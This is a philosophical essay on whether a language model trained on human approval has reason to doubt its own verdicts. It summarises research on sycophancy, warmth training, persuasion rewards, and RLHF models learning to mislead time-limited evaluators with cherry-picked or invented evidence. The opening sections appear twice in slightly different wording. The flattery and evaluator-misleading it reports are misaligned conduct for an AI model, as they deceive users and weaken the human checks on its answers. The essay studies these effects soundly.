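# Can an agent rationally keep trusting its conclusions when its dispositions were shaped by optimisation?

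## What is the problem?

Every agent's way of forming opinions comes from evolution, upbringing or, if the agent is a computer program, training. Sometimes the agent later learns that this process favoured something other than truth. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have long asked whether learning this gives the agent a reason to doubt its conclusions, and they call arguments for doubt on these grounds debunking arguments. Most of their cases concern humans. But language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, now raise the question in a form that researchers can test, because developers train them partly on human approval.

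Suppose a company trains a chat assistant on people's ratings of its answers. A woman who wants to open a bakery pastes in her business plan and asks whether it is sound. The assistant works through the rent, the margins and the likely number of customers, and concludes that it is. She then pastes in a page from the company's website, where the company admits that the ratings had rewarded agreement with the user, but adds that it corrected this with further training before releasing the assistant. Nothing on the page is about bakeries. Should the assistant still think the plan is sound?

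Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it markedly more sycophantic, meaning readier to affirm a person's stated or implied view even when that view is false or ill-judged. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. One user reported that the model had called a gag product genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days, replacing the faulty model with an older one. The bakery assistant, by contrast, is the faulty model after more training, so it still has any faults that the repair missed.

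Developers also write to their models about such faults. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says that its training methods "remain imperfect and imprecise" and that a commercial incentive might affect which traits it brings out. Anthropic hopes that Claude can meet evidence of its own flaws as ethical people do, without giving up its deeper commitments. That is reasonable advice about commitments, which an agent can partly choose to keep. It doesn't help with the bakery, because resolving to keep believing that a plan is sound doesn't make it sound.

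The case raises three questions. Does the history of its training give the assistant any reason to doubt its verdict? If so, is the reason strong enough to make it withdraw the verdict, or only to take a few points off its confidence? And does learning of the correction cancel that reason? People who answer yes to the first question can still disagree about the others. One person might think the reason is weak, because ratings seldom distort a judgement about rent and margins. Another might think it is very strong but that the correction is good enough to cancel it.

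### Optimisation and its target

Optimisation here means any process that selects or adjusts dispositions by how well they score on some target. In natural selection the target is survival and reproduction. Early humans who ran from tigers left more descendants than those who did not, whatever they were thinking as they ran. Wollen (2021), in *Darwin's "horrid" doubt, in context*, retells an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. A man called Paul mistakes a tiger for the starting signal of a cross-country race, and this false belief saves him by making him run.

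Wollen grants that the example is far-fetched. It also shows only that false beliefs can score well, not how often they do. If the race course led past the tiger, Paul's belief would get him eaten. A false belief that produces the right action in one situation will tend to produce the wrong one in others, which is some reason to expect selection to favour true beliefs, at least about tigers.

Approval training is the other standard example. People compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a "reward model" that predicts which answers they prefer, and further training makes high-scoring answers more frequent. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this procedure (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). In it the trained model gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with probability

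$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before approval training, *r* is the score from the reward model, and β measures how hard the training pushes.

In a made-up example, before approval training the model responds to the bakery plan with "there is a hole in this" 60% of the time and "this is sound" 40% of the time. The reward model scores "this is sound", the pleasant answer, one point higher. Under the formula, training raises the share of pleasant answers from 40% to 64% with β = 1, and to 93% with β = 3. Whether the plan really has a hole affects these figures only through *r*, to the extent that the people who rate answers notice the truth and prefer it.

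The training target and the truth often coincide. OpenAI lists correctness among the things it tries to reward, alongside whether users like the answer. The gap between target and truth will therefore be wider for some questions than for others. A rater can check a piece of arithmetic in a minute and will usually mark a wrong answer down. Hardly anyone can check a five-year forecast for a bakery, and the person who asked for it hopes for a particular answer. The formula gives only the direction of the effect, so how much approval training moves models towards agreement has to be measured.

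### Defeaters, higher-order evidence and reliability

A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens the justification of a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes several kinds, of which two matter most. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false. For example, a walker thinks she sees a sheep in a field, but the owner tells her that there are no sheep in it. An undercutting defeater instead weakens the support for the belief. For example, a visitor to a factory thinks the widgets on the line are red because they look red, then learns that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but the visitor can no longer tell from how they look.

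If the bakery's lease set the rent at twice the figure in the plan, that would rebut the assistant's verdict that the plan is sound. The developer's page bears instead on whether that verdict is good evidence of the plan's soundness, and contains no evidence against the plan itself. Defeat can also be partial, leaving a belief with less justification than before but still with some, so the strength of the reason is a separate question. A defeater can itself be defeated. For example, the visitor might hear from a second employee that the lamps were off when he looked. News of a correction is supposed to defeat the assistant's reason for doubt in the same way.

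Many epistemologists would class the page as higher-order evidence, which is stranger than the ordinary undercutter it has resembled so far. Higher-order evidence is evidence about whether one's reasoning was sound, as distinct from evidence about the question one reasoned about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* sets out the stock example in detail. A pilot called Aisha works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, and her evidence does support this, to a degree of 0.99. Then she notices her altitude. At that height a lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's reasoning while leaving her feeling clear-headed, and pilots who do such calculations there get them right only half the time.

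Some philosophers think that Aisha must now lower her confidence, because it would be reckless to head out over the Pacific. Others answer that oxygen doesn't affect how much fuel is in the tank, and that her gauges support the same conclusion as before. Both views are hard to give up, and much of the dispute over debunking arguments concerns the conflict between them.

Aisha is worse placed than the visitor to the factory. He can still say that he responded sensibly to what he saw. She has to wonder whether her gauges ever supported her answer, and she cannot settle it by pointing out that her sums came out right, because her sums are what she has reason to doubt. Her trouble is also hers alone. A colleague on the ground with the same figures could ignore the altitude, just as a human accountant who had read the bakery plan and approved it could ignore the developer's page. (The owner could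 not, if all she has to go on is the assistant's word. To her the page is like hearing that a clock has stopped.)

In one respect, though, the assistant is more like the visitor than like Aisha. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Joshua DiPaolo's observation that a red lamp undercuts the belief that a wall is red but not the belief that it isn't red, while higher-order evidence typically undercuts whatever the person concluded. Lack of oxygen can make the answer to a sum too high or too low, whereas a reward for agreement biases the assistant only towards agreeing. The owner plainly hoped for a yes, so if the assistant had told her that her bakery would fail, the page would have given it little reason to reconsider. The assistant therefore has a defect in its own judgement, as Aisha may have, but the direction of the bias is known, and the reason for doubt is stronger when the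 verdict is the one the owner wanted.

It also depends on reliability, the tendency of a faculty or method to produce true beliefs in the conditions where it is used. A stopped clock is right twice a day but is still unreliable. Conditions matter because an assistant can be excellent at adding up costs but poor at judging plans for people who want good news. Aisha at least knows her figure, 50%, whereas the developer's page gives the assistant no figure. The developer discloses there that training rewarded agreement, but not how many verdicts changed as a result, in which subjects, or how many the later round changed back.

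### Doubt about one subject and doubt about everything

A doubt that starts from the agent's history may be local, limited to one subject or kind of question, or global, covering all the agent's faculties. The bakery assistant could distrust only its verdicts on plans whose authors hope for praise. Or it could distrust everything it does, including the way it reads developers' pages, because the same training shaped all of it. Plantinga argues that a doubt this wide also defeats the beliefs that gave rise to it.

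The global version is the older one. In *Meditation I* (1641), Descartes asked how he could know that an all-powerful God had not made him so that he went wrong even when he added two and three. He expected that some readers would rather deny that there is such a God, and replied that this makes matters worse. Whether he came about by fate, by chance or through an endless series of causes, the less power his author had, the likelier it is that he is imperfect enough to be always deceived. Two centuries later, Charles Darwin worried about one particular origin, descent from lower animals. In the letter *To William Graham 3 July 1881*, he shared the philosopher's conviction that the universe is not the result of chance. But he confessed to a "horrid doubt" whether the convictions of a mind with that origin deserve any trust, and asked whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey.

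Darwin worried that a mind descended from humble ancestors might be unreliable, and Descartes had the same worry about a mind created by a feeble maker. Neither worry quite fits approval training, which is powerful and directed by people, with some care, at a target other than truth. Descartes also considered a maker who has ample power but still allows him to err, which is a closer match.

Wollen examined Darwin's letters and autobiographical notes and found that his doubts about the mind were limited to abstruse questions of metaphysics and theology and to beliefs based on intuition without reasoning from evidence. In the notes, for instance, Darwin asks whether the human mind can be trusted when it draws "such grand conclusions" about God. He seems never to have doubted his own theory on these grounds. Later writers often quote him as though he had doubted everything.

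Graham thought the doubt could not stay so narrow. In *From William Graham*, his reply within about a month, he pointed out that human reasoning also developed from that of animals and nobody suspects it for that reason, so he asked why we should suspect the faculty that supplies reasoning with its data. He concluded that evolution gives us no reason to suspect either, but one could equally conclude that both are suspect. I think his argument shows fairly clearly that anyone who limits the doubt needs a reason for drawing the limit where they do. Descent from animals isn't enough by itself, because all human faculties share it. A defender of Darwin could add that our ancestors' reasoning about food and predators was constantly corrected, while their speculation about first causes never was. The bakery assistant can draw the limit more easily, because it can read on the developer's page what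 training rewarded. It should first doubt its answers to questions where an answer could win agreement without being true.

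## What is the problem?

An agent's way of forming opinions comes from evolution, upbringing or, if the agent is a computer program, training. Sometimes the agent later learns that the process favoured something other than truth. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have long asked whether this discovery gives the agent a reason to doubt its opinions. An argument that it does is called a debunking argument. Most of the cases philosophers discuss concern human beings, but language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, now raise the question in a form that researchers can test, because developers train them partly on human approval.

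Suppose a company trains a chat assistant on people's ratings of its answers. A woman who wants to open a bakery pastes in her business plan and asks whether it is sound. The assistant works through the rent, the margins and the likely number of customers, and concludes that it is. She then pastes in a page from the company's website. The company admits there that the ratings rewarded agreement with the user, but says it corrected this with a later round of training before releasing the assistant. Nothing on the page is about bakeries. Should the assistant still think the plan is sound?

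Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning readier to affirm a person's stated or implied view even when that view is false or ill-judged. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI tentatively put part of the blame on a new training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* reports that, according to one user, the model had described a gag product as genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Within days, OpenAI began replacing the updated model with an older one. The bakery case is different because the assistant there is the faulty model after more training, so it still has any faults that the repair missed.

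Developers also write to their models about such faults. In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says that its training methods "remain imperfect and imprecise" and that a commercial incentive might affect which traits it brings out. It hopes that Claude can respond to evidence of its own flaws as ethical people do, without giving up its deeper commitments. That is reasonable advice about commitments, which an agent can partly choose to keep. It doesn't help with the bakery plan, because resolving to keep believing that a plan is sound doesn't make it sound.

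The case raises three questions. Does the history of its training give the assistant any reason to doubt its verdict? If so, is that reason strong enough to make it withdraw the verdict, or only to lower its confidence by a few points? And does learning of the correction cancel that reason? A yes to the first question doesn't settle the other two. Someone might think the history gives only a weak reason for doubt, because ratings seldom distort judgements about rent and margins. Someone else might think the reason is very strong but the correction is good enough to cancel it.

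### Optimisation and its target

Optimisation, which here includes both evolution and training, is any process that selects or adjusts dispositions by how well they score on some target. In natural selection, the target is survival and reproduction. Early humans who ran from tigers left more descendants than those who did not, whatever they were thinking as they ran. Wollen (2021), in *Darwin’s “horrid” doubt, in context*, uses the example of a man called Paul to illustrate a point made by the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. Paul mistakes a tiger for the starting signal of a cross-country race, and running saves him even though his belief is false.

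Wollen grants that the example is far-fetched. It shows that false beliefs can score well, but not how often they do. If the race course led past the tiger, Paul's belief would get him eaten. A false belief that produces the right action in one situation will tend to produce the wrong one in others. This is some reason to expect selection to favour true beliefs, at least about immediate dangers such as tigers.

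Approval training is the other standard example. People compare pairs of answers, the developer fits a "reward model" that predicts which answers they prefer, and further training makes high-scoring answers more frequent. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this procedure (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). In it the trained model gives answer *y* to prompt *x* with probability

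$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before approval training, *r* is the score from the reward model, and β measures how hard the training pushes.

In a made-up example, before approval training, 60% of the model's answers about the bakery plan are "there is a hole in this" and 40% are "this is sound". The reward model scores "this is sound" one point higher. Training then raises the share of that answer from 40% to 64% with β = 1, and to 93% with β = 3. Whether the plan really has a hole affects these shares only through *r*, to the extent that the people who rate answers notice which answers are true and prefer them.

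What training rewards is often also what is true. OpenAI lists correctness among the things it tries to reward, along with whether users like the answer. The gap between target and truth will therefore be wider for some questions than for others. A rater can check arithmetic in a minute and will usually mark a wrong answer down, but hardly anyone can check a five-year forecast for a bakery, and the person who asked for it has hopes about the answer. Only measurement can settle how far approval training moves models towards agreeing with users.

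### Defeaters, higher-order evidence and reliability

A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens the justification of a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes several kinds, of which two matter most. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false. For example, a walker thinks she sees a sheep in a field, and the owner tells her that there are no sheep in it. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the belief. For example, a visitor to a factory thinks that the widgets on the line are red because they look red, and then learns that red lamps are shining on them. Their looking red is no longer good evidence that they are red, although they may be.

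If the bakery's lease set the rent at twice the figure in the plan, that would rebut the assistant's verdict that the plan is sound. The developer's page contains no such evidence against the plan, but it bears on whether the assistant's verdict is good evidence that the plan is sound. Defeat can also be partial, leaving a belief less justified than before but still somewhat justified, which is why the strength of the reason is a separate question. A defeater can itself be defeated. For example, the visitor might hear from a second employee that the lamps were off when he looked. News of a correction might do the same for the assistant.

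So far the page looks like an ordinary undercutter, but it also looks like something stranger, called higher-order evidence. This is evidence about whether one's reasoning was sound, rather than about the question one reasoned about. A man who feels fit to drive and then counts the empty glasses in front of him has evidence of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* details the stock example, in which a pilot called Aisha works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her evidence does support this, to a degree of 0.99. Then she notices her altitude. At that height a lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's reasoning while leaving her feeling clear-headed, and pilots who do such calculations there get them right only half the time.

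Philosophers disagree about whether Aisha must now lower her confidence, and both views are hard to give up. Some think she must, since it would be reckless to head out over the Pacific. Others answer that oxygen has nothing to do with how much fuel is in the tank, and that her gauge readings support the same conclusion as before.

Aisha is worse placed than the visitor to the factory. He can still maintain that he responded sensibly to what he saw. She has to wonder whether her gauges ever supported her answer, and she cannot settle it by pointing out that her sums came out right, because her sums are what she has reason to doubt. Her trouble is also hers alone. A colleague on the ground with the same figures could ignore the altitude, just as a human accountant who had read the bakery plan and approved it could ignore the developer's page. (The owner could not, if all she has to go on is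 the assistant's word. To her the page is like hearing that a clock has stopped.)

In one respect, though, the assistant is more like the visitor than like Aisha. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an observation by the philosopher Joshua DiPaolo: a red lamp gives someone reason to doubt the belief that a wall is red but no reason to doubt the belief that it is not red, while higher-order evidence typically gives a person reason to doubt whatever they concluded. Lack of oxygen can cause errors in a sum in either direction, but a reward for agreement pushes the assistant towards agreeing. The owner plainly hoped for a yes, so if the assistant had told her that her bakery would fail, the page would have given it little reason to reconsider. The assistant may therefore have a defect in its own judgement, as Aisha may, but its defect would bias it in a known direction, so the strength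 of the reason for doubt depends on which verdict it reached.

It also depends on reliability, the tendency of a faculty or method to produce true beliefs in the conditions where the agent uses it. A stopped clock is unreliable even though it is right twice a day. The definition includes conditions because an assistant can be excellent at adding up costs but poor at judging plans for people who want good news. Aisha knows her figure, 50%, but the assistant doesn't know its own. The developer disclosed that training rewarded agreement, but not how many verdicts changed as a result, in which subjects, or how many the later round changed back.

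### Doubt about one subject and doubt about everything

A doubt based on the agent's history can be local, covering one subject or kind of question, or global, covering every faculty the agent has. The bakery assistant could distrust only its verdicts on plans whose authors hope for praise. It could also reason that the same training shaped everything it does, including how it reads developers' pages, and distrust all of it. Plantinga argues that if a belief in unguided evolution leads to global doubt, that doubt defeats the belief too.

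The global version is older. In *Meditation I* (1641), Descartes asked how he could know that an all-powerful God had not made him such that he goes wrong even when he adds two and three. He expected some readers to deny that such a God exists rather than accept this doubt. He replied that this makes matters worse, because the less powerful his original cause was, the more likely he is to be so imperfect that he is always wrong, whether he came about by fate, by chance or through an endless series of causes. Charles Darwin later raised a similar doubt about a particular origin. In the letter *To William Graham 3 July 1881*, he agreed with Graham, a philosopher and political economist who had written a book on science and religion, that the universe is not the result of chance. But he had a "horrid doubt" whether the convictions of a mind that developed from the minds of lower animals deserve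 any trust, and asked whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey's mind.

Darwin worried that the human mind might be untrustworthy because it descended from the minds of lower animals, and Descartes worried that a feeble maker might have left him prone to error. Approval training is powerful, and people direct it with some care, but its target is approval rather than truth, so neither worry quite fits. Descartes also considered a maker who has ample power but still allows him to err, which comes closer.

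Wollen went through Darwin's letters and autobiographical notes and found that he doubted the human mind's reliability only on abstruse questions of metaphysics and theology and for beliefs that rest on intuition rather than evidence. Later writers often quote him as though he had doubted everything. In the notes, Darwin wonders whether the human mind can be trusted when it draws "such grand conclusions", meaning conclusions about God. On Wollen's reading, these do not include even the conclusion that humans evolved.

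In his reply, *From William Graham*, Graham saw no reason why the doubt should fall on intuition in particular. He pointed out that human reasoning also developed from that of animals and nobody suspects it on that account, so he asked why we should suspect the faculty that supplies its data. He concluded that evolution casts no suspicion on either, though one could also use the argument to suspect both. Either way, limiting the doubt to one faculty requires a reason, and descent from animals isn't enough by itself, since every human faculty shares it. A defender of Darwin could add that experience constantly corrected our ancestors' reasoning about food and predators but never their speculation about first causes. The doubt is easier to limit for the bakery assistant, because the developer said that training rewarded agreement, so it falls first on questions where agreement and truth can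 differ.

### When the agent is a language model

An agent here is anything that takes in information, reaches conclusions and can revise them. A conclusion is an answer that the agent reaches by reasoning and then relies on. For example, an assistant that has concluded that a business owner's plan is sound will base its advice on that conclusion if the owner next asks how much to borrow.

Philosophers disagree about what it is to have a belief. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that having beliefs and desires means behaving in ways that others can suitably interpret as rational in light of them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this idea to a program, built on a language model, whose starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Without that goal, little unifies the program's many conversations that day or explains why a party gradually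 took shape.

Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. In each of three settings, they asked a range of models 16 questions about each of 500 cases. The settings were deciding whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease, playing the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. They used a model's answers to some of the questions to infer a single number for each case, the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict its remaining answers. The predictions ranked the answers correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones.

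The test measures whether a model's answers are coherent, not whether they are true. A model that overrated every business plan by the same amount, however the question was worded, could easily pass. A model might also give the owner a different estimate from the one it holds, to please them. The bakery case assumes that "sound" is the estimate the assistant actually works with.

There is also some doubt about whether the belief would belong to the underlying network, the persona it adopts, or the single running copy talking to the owner. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's estimates shift meaningfully while it deliberates, so that it sometimes makes sense to credit a running copy with beliefs of its own. The developer's page matters on any of these views, because approval training altered the network that every copy and persona runs on.

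We can therefore ask the question about the bakery without deciding whether models believe things in the full human sense. The assistant has given an answer, can attach a probability to it, and can change both after reading the page. Anyone who dislikes the word "belief" can replace it with the number that Smolin and Wilder infer, and ask whether that number should fall.

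## What does rewarding agreement or persuasion do to an agent's answers?

Approval training makes high-scoring answers more frequent, so whether it makes a model more agreeable depends on whether agreement scores higher than correction. Shapira and colleagues trace the problem from human raters to the reward model and then to the trained model. We can use their idealised account to calculate how far training could have moved an answer.

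### From the raters to the answers

Suppose raters see two replies to the bakery owner, one that agrees with her and one that corrects her, and 73 out of 100 prefer the one that agrees. The reward model has to assign scores that account for such choices. In the widely used Bradley-Terry version, the probability that raters prefer answer *y* to answer *y′* depends only on the difference between their scores:

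$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

A 73% preference corresponds to a one-point difference, and an even split corresponds to no difference. Agreement can gain an overall advantage only from comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one.

Raters might prefer agreement because it feels kinder, even when they don't share the user's belief. They might also hold the same mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that this second bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. If they are right, thumbs-up clicks are a risky signal, because they come from users rating answers to their own prompts.

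Raters can choose agreement in most comparisons without agreeing replies scoring higher on average, because the scores also depend on how strong each preference is. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, yet the agreeing replies score slightly lower on average than the corrections.

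Training then acts on the scores. For any trait that an answer either has or lacks, such as agreeing with the user's false belief, Shapira and colleagues show that the share of answers with the trait changes by

$$\frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

Here $p_1$ is the share of the starting model's answers that agree, and $p_0$ is the share that correct, so they add up to 1. The strength of the optimisation is β, as before. $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing answers, where *r* is an answer's score, and $m_0$ is the same average over the correcting answers. *Z* is the average over all answers, $p_1m_1+p_0m_0$, which keeps the new shares adding up to 1.

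Suppose 30% of the starting model's answers agree with the user, agreeing earns 1, correcting earns 0, and β is 1. Then $m_1$ is *e*, or about 2.72, $m_0$ is 1, and *Z* is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1, or about 1.52. The share of answers that agree rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 / 1.52, or about 0.24, which takes it from 30% to about 54%. The model now agrees with the user more often than it corrects them.

The product $p_1p_0$ is largest when the starting model is evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the amplification effectively disappears if the starting model is confident in what it knows, whatever the user believes. This is true only when the optimisation is fairly weak, because the formula implies that training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, which is $e^{\beta}$ in the example. A large enough multiplier makes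 agreement likely however unlikely it was at the start, provided its probability was not zero.

| Answers that agree before training | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 30% | 54% | 98% |
| 50% | 73% | 99% |

For the bakery assistant, this gives some reason to trust its arithmetic more than its forecast. The starting model almost certainly multiplied the monthly rent by twelve correctly nearly every time, but it may well have been split on whether enough customers would come. The model's confidence before approval training is what matters. If the assistant is now 93% sure that the plan is sound, the starting model may already have been sure, or training may have raised its confidence from 40%. A starting model that almost always agreed would also show little change, and its agreement could still be wrong.

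Stronger optimisation doesn't always produce more agreement. Suppose replies that agree always score 1, while one in twenty corrections scores 3 and the rest score 0. If 30% of replies agree at first, agreement rises to 37% at optimisation strength β = 1 but falls to 13% at β = 2, because stronger optimisation increasingly favours the highest-scoring replies, which here are corrections.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took questions with known answers and added a mistaken belief from the user, such as that muscle turns into fat if you stop exercising. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They then had a separate model write several replies to each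 prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it scored higher and less common on the others.

So the reward usually favoured the truth, at least on questions of this kind. The 30 to 40% figure may even be too high, because the researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of replies, and the reward models may have scored one set higher for its encouraging tone. But a rater could look up the answers to these questions, unlike the bakery's five-year forecast.

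### Training for warmth

A developer can also make a model less accurate without asking anyone to rate its answers. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations between people and a chatbot and told GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing their content or factual accuracy. They trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies, then compared each model with its original version on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

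On plain questions, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' (8.6 on the medical questions and 4.9 on the trivia), although the abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points. The gap was 11 points when the user also stated a wrong belief, and 11.9 when the user said they were sad without stating any belief. It narrowed to 5.2 points when the user expressed deference to the model.

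To test whether any extra training on this material would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. Warmth is therefore the most likely cause, though the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too.

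The researchers did not reward false answers. The paper suggests that warmth in human writing tends to go with not contradicting people, so a model that learns one picks up some of the other. If so, a list of what a developer rewarded won't show everything that training changed. Training these models to be friendly was a reason to check their medical advice, even though such training sounds harmless.

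Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose that a reply is sycophantic only if three conditions hold: the user has signalled a belief, preference or self-image, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift makes the reply epistemically worse, for example by dropping a caveat or leaving a premise unexamined. On this definition, warmth and agreement are not sycophantic in themselves, and a sycophantic reply can be true. Suppose an assistant tells a bakery owner that their plan is sound because the owner hopes to hear it, and skips over the weak part of the forecast. If the plan is in fact sound, the verdict is true but still sycophantic, and the assistant could lack justification for it.

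### Which stage of training is responsible?

Developers first train a "base model" to predict text. They usually then train it to imitate example conversations (supervised fine-tuning), and after that to produce answers that score well in comparisons. Shapira and colleagues' account concerns this last stage. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 model versions from five families, covering every stage they could get, on four sets of multiple-choice questions.

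They measured how far a suggestion moves a model separately from how strongly the model favoured its answer beforehand. Suppose a model gives its own answer a probability of 80% and a wrong alternative 10%. Its lead is the natural logarithm of 80/10, or about 2.1. The user then says "I think the answer is B", naming the alternative, which reduces the lead by 1.5, so the model keeps its answer. If the lead had started at 1, the same suggestion would have changed the answer. A model that rarely changes its answers may therefore be resistant to suggestion, or it may just start with large leads.

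Every base model already shifted its answers somewhat towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted them more when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues chose ten comparisons of this sort, such as strong wording against weak. The difference went in the same direction in the base model and the finished model trained from it in 196 of 200 cases. Not all of this is deference to authority, since merely mentioning an option ("One of the listed options is B") had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

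Later training made the models much firmer, with leads about two to twenty times as large, but mostly not much more accurate. This gives the bakery assistant another reason not to treat its own confidence as strong evidence that it is right.

The result was different in conversation. After the model had answered correctly, the researchers replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving an argument. The base models mostly kept their answers, though one could not be included because it stopped answering with a letter. The finished models dropped more than half of the correct answers they had held loosely, and between 6 and 52% of those they had held most firmly. When the user's reply named a wrong alternative, models that had gone through later training switched to it in 61 to 100% of cases, compared with 12 to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

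This habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu models, it was worst at that stage, and preference training reduced it. In the OLMo models, it grew at every stage. So amplification through ratings can't fully explain the habit. Ratings may still contribute to it even during supervised fine-tuning, because the example conversations often come from other chatbots that were themselves trained for approval.

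The results suggest that the developer's page gives only one source of the bakery assistant's fault. The assistant would probably have deferred somewhat to the owner's hopes even without any ratings. But we can't assume the percentages apply to it, because the main experiments used models of seven or eight billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards, and read off a single-letter answer with no reasoning beforehand.

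### Rewarding persuasion

Rewarding an agent for persuading a sceptical owner might have different effects from rewarding it for agreeing with an owner who hopes for a yes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models, which was instructed to argue for a set position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

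In one experiment, researchers trained a reward model to predict which reply would move a person's opinion most. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the reward model picked one. For the open models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy differed much more between two releases of GPT-4o that the researchers believe are equal in size. The newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed between the two, so this comparison can't show that a reward for persuasion was responsible.

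Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that falsehoods were not what made the models persuasive. When they told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness correlated instead with the number of checkable claims per conversation, whether true or false. The models apparently persuaded people by making many factual claims, and the more they made, the more they got wrong. Telling the newer GPT-4o to argue using information cut its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

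Across the whole study, 81% of claims were still accurate, but about 30% were inaccurate in the combination of model and methods estimated to be most persuasive. A reward for persuasion therefore gives only limited reason to doubt any single claim. But a conclusion that depends on twenty claims, each probably true, can easily depend on several false ones.

An earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when the people a model persuades are also the ones checking its work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. They used two reward models, one built from human judgements of such arguments and the other from people's general preferences between chatbots. Evaluators then had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right. Training raised their approval rate by 6.0 percentage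 points with the first reward model and 9.4 with the second, but barely increased how often the answers were correct.

On questions that both the original and the trained model answered wrongly, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the original model's answers and 65.1% of the trained model's. With the second reward model, the figures were 46.7% and 70.2%. The evaluators reported cherry-picked or invented evidence, and arguments that were consistent but untrue. A similar experiment with programs produced code that was harder to read and still passed the evaluators' own tests.

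The experiment used small models from 2023 and gave evaluators only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Evaluators with more time would presumably have caught more errors. But the experiment shows how rewarding a model for approval can weaken the human check meant to keep its answers honest. If training selected an assistant's argument for being convincing, a bakery owner who finds it convincing has learned less than she thinks.

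### Distorted answers and distorted representations

All these measurements concern what models write. When a model wrongly writes "this is sound" about a plan, training may have distorted what the model represents as true, so that its internal estimate of the plan is wrong. Or training may have distorted only the model's answers, and its internal estimate still puts the plan's chances low. A representation here is an internal state that carries information about how things are and that the model can use in other tasks.

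Approval training could distort only the answers an assistant states, or it could distort the estimates behind them. In the first case, the estimates could still be good, and the assistant should trust its stated answers less than its analysis. In the second, it has no better estimate to fall back on. The reward depends only on the text, so it doesn't distinguish between these cases.

Some distortions clearly affect only the answers. Hackenburg and colleagues picked the most persuasive of a dozen replies without changing the model that wrote them, so their selection can't have altered anything the model represents. The same is true of the test in which Shapira and colleagues kept the highest-scoring reply.

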